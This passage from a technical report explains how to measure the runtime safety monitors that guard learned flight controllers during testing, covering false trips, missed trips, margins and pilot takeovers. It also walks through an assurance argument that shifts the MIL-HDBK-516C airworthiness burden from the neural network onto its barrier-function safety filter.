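- Safety trips, with the limit involved and the aircraft's speed, attitude and rotation at that moment.
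- False trips, in which the aircraft would have stayed within its limits anyway.
- Missed trips, in which the aircraft broke a limit and the monitor acted too late or not at all.
- The smallest margin to each limit on every run, including uneventful ones.
- Recovery outcomes, such as the peak load, the height lost and the time until the aircraft was steady.
- Pilot takeovers and the reason for each.

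Margins matter because a count of successes doesn't show how close each run came to breaking a rule. If the separation rule is 1,000 feet, passes at 3,000 feet and at 1,010 feet both count as successes, but a series of passes at 1,010 feet is a warning. The reasons for takeovers matter too. Singletary and colleagues report that the pilot ended one Guardrails test by taking over from the filter, but they still counted every test point as a success.

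False trips are hard to count because nobody can repeat a flight exactly with the monitor switched off. In simulation, researchers can run the same scenario with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes driving studies that counted avoided accidents and needless interventions this way. The survey also cites a comparison in which simulation exposed safety violations that tests on isolated components had missed. A flight-test team could similarly start a simulation from the recorded state just before each trip and let the agent continue.

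False trips should also be reported per hour, because a small percentage of time steps can still mean frequent alarms. Terrosi and colleagues reported false-alarm rates of 0.4% to 1% in a simulation that ran at 10 steps a second. If 0.5% of those steps raised false alarms, evenly spread, one would sound every 20 seconds.

### An argument built for MIL-HDBK-516C

Even a complete test report must be combined with other evidence, because no feasible number of flights can cover every possible state. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), named safety assurance as one of the field's two most critical gaps.

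An assurance argument is a tree of claims, with the main claim at the top, the claims that together support it below, and evidence at the end of each branch. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) wrote one for a neural network whose commands pass through a safety filter with barrier functions. They wanted to satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria, which assume that engineers can verify the controller directly.

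They examined two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all of the system's functions. For these, the argument moves the burden from the network to the filter:

1. The combined system keeps the aircraft within its safety limits, even when the network issues an unsafe command.
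2. This is true because every command passes through the filter, and the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the limits.
3. The filter can do this because a reliable algorithm finds such a command in time, and because the barrier functions are correct and can all be satisfied together.
4. The barrier functions are correct because the limits, the aircraft model and the assumed disturbances are correct, and because the aircraft follows its commands closely enough.

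Conventional tests of typical and extreme cases directly but only partly support the top claim. The whole argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, mostly from mathematics, requirements analysis, simulation and expert review.

The design was abstract and has not flown. A team that did fly it could add its flight data to the branches where analysis depends on assumptions:

| Claim | Evidence from analysis | Flight data that could test it |
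|---|---|---|
| The limits cover the hazards | Hazard analysis and expert review | Dangerous events that broke no limit |
| The aircraft model is good enough | Comparison with a more detailed simulation | Measured responses to commands |
| The filter can satisfy all limits together | Mathematical proof | Runs near several limits at once |
| The filter finishes in time | Analysis of the computing load | Logged calculation times |
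| The aircraft follows its commands closely | Simulated tracking errors | Overshoots, such as those in the Guardrails load tests |

A single flight can refute a claim. If the engineers' argument relies on their assumption that the load will exceed the command by at most 0.1 g, and in one flight it exceeds the command by 0.15 g, they have to widen the margin or improve the model, no matter how many earlier flights went well.

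Some claims may prove unsupportable before any flight. Sometimes no command satisfied all thirteen of the spacecraft filter's limits, so its designers would have had to change the limits to support the third claim in the table. The first claim depends on analyses such as STPA, which exposed gaps in the XQ-58A's protections before the aircraft flew with an agent.

Rowanhill and colleagues acknowledged that their argument only partly meets criterion 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent. If the filter has no limit for separation from other aircraft, for example, the argument provides no evidence that the aircraft will avoid colliding with them. They also lacked time to analyse other important sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour. Domain experts and regulators would still have to judge whether the argument is strong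 enough.
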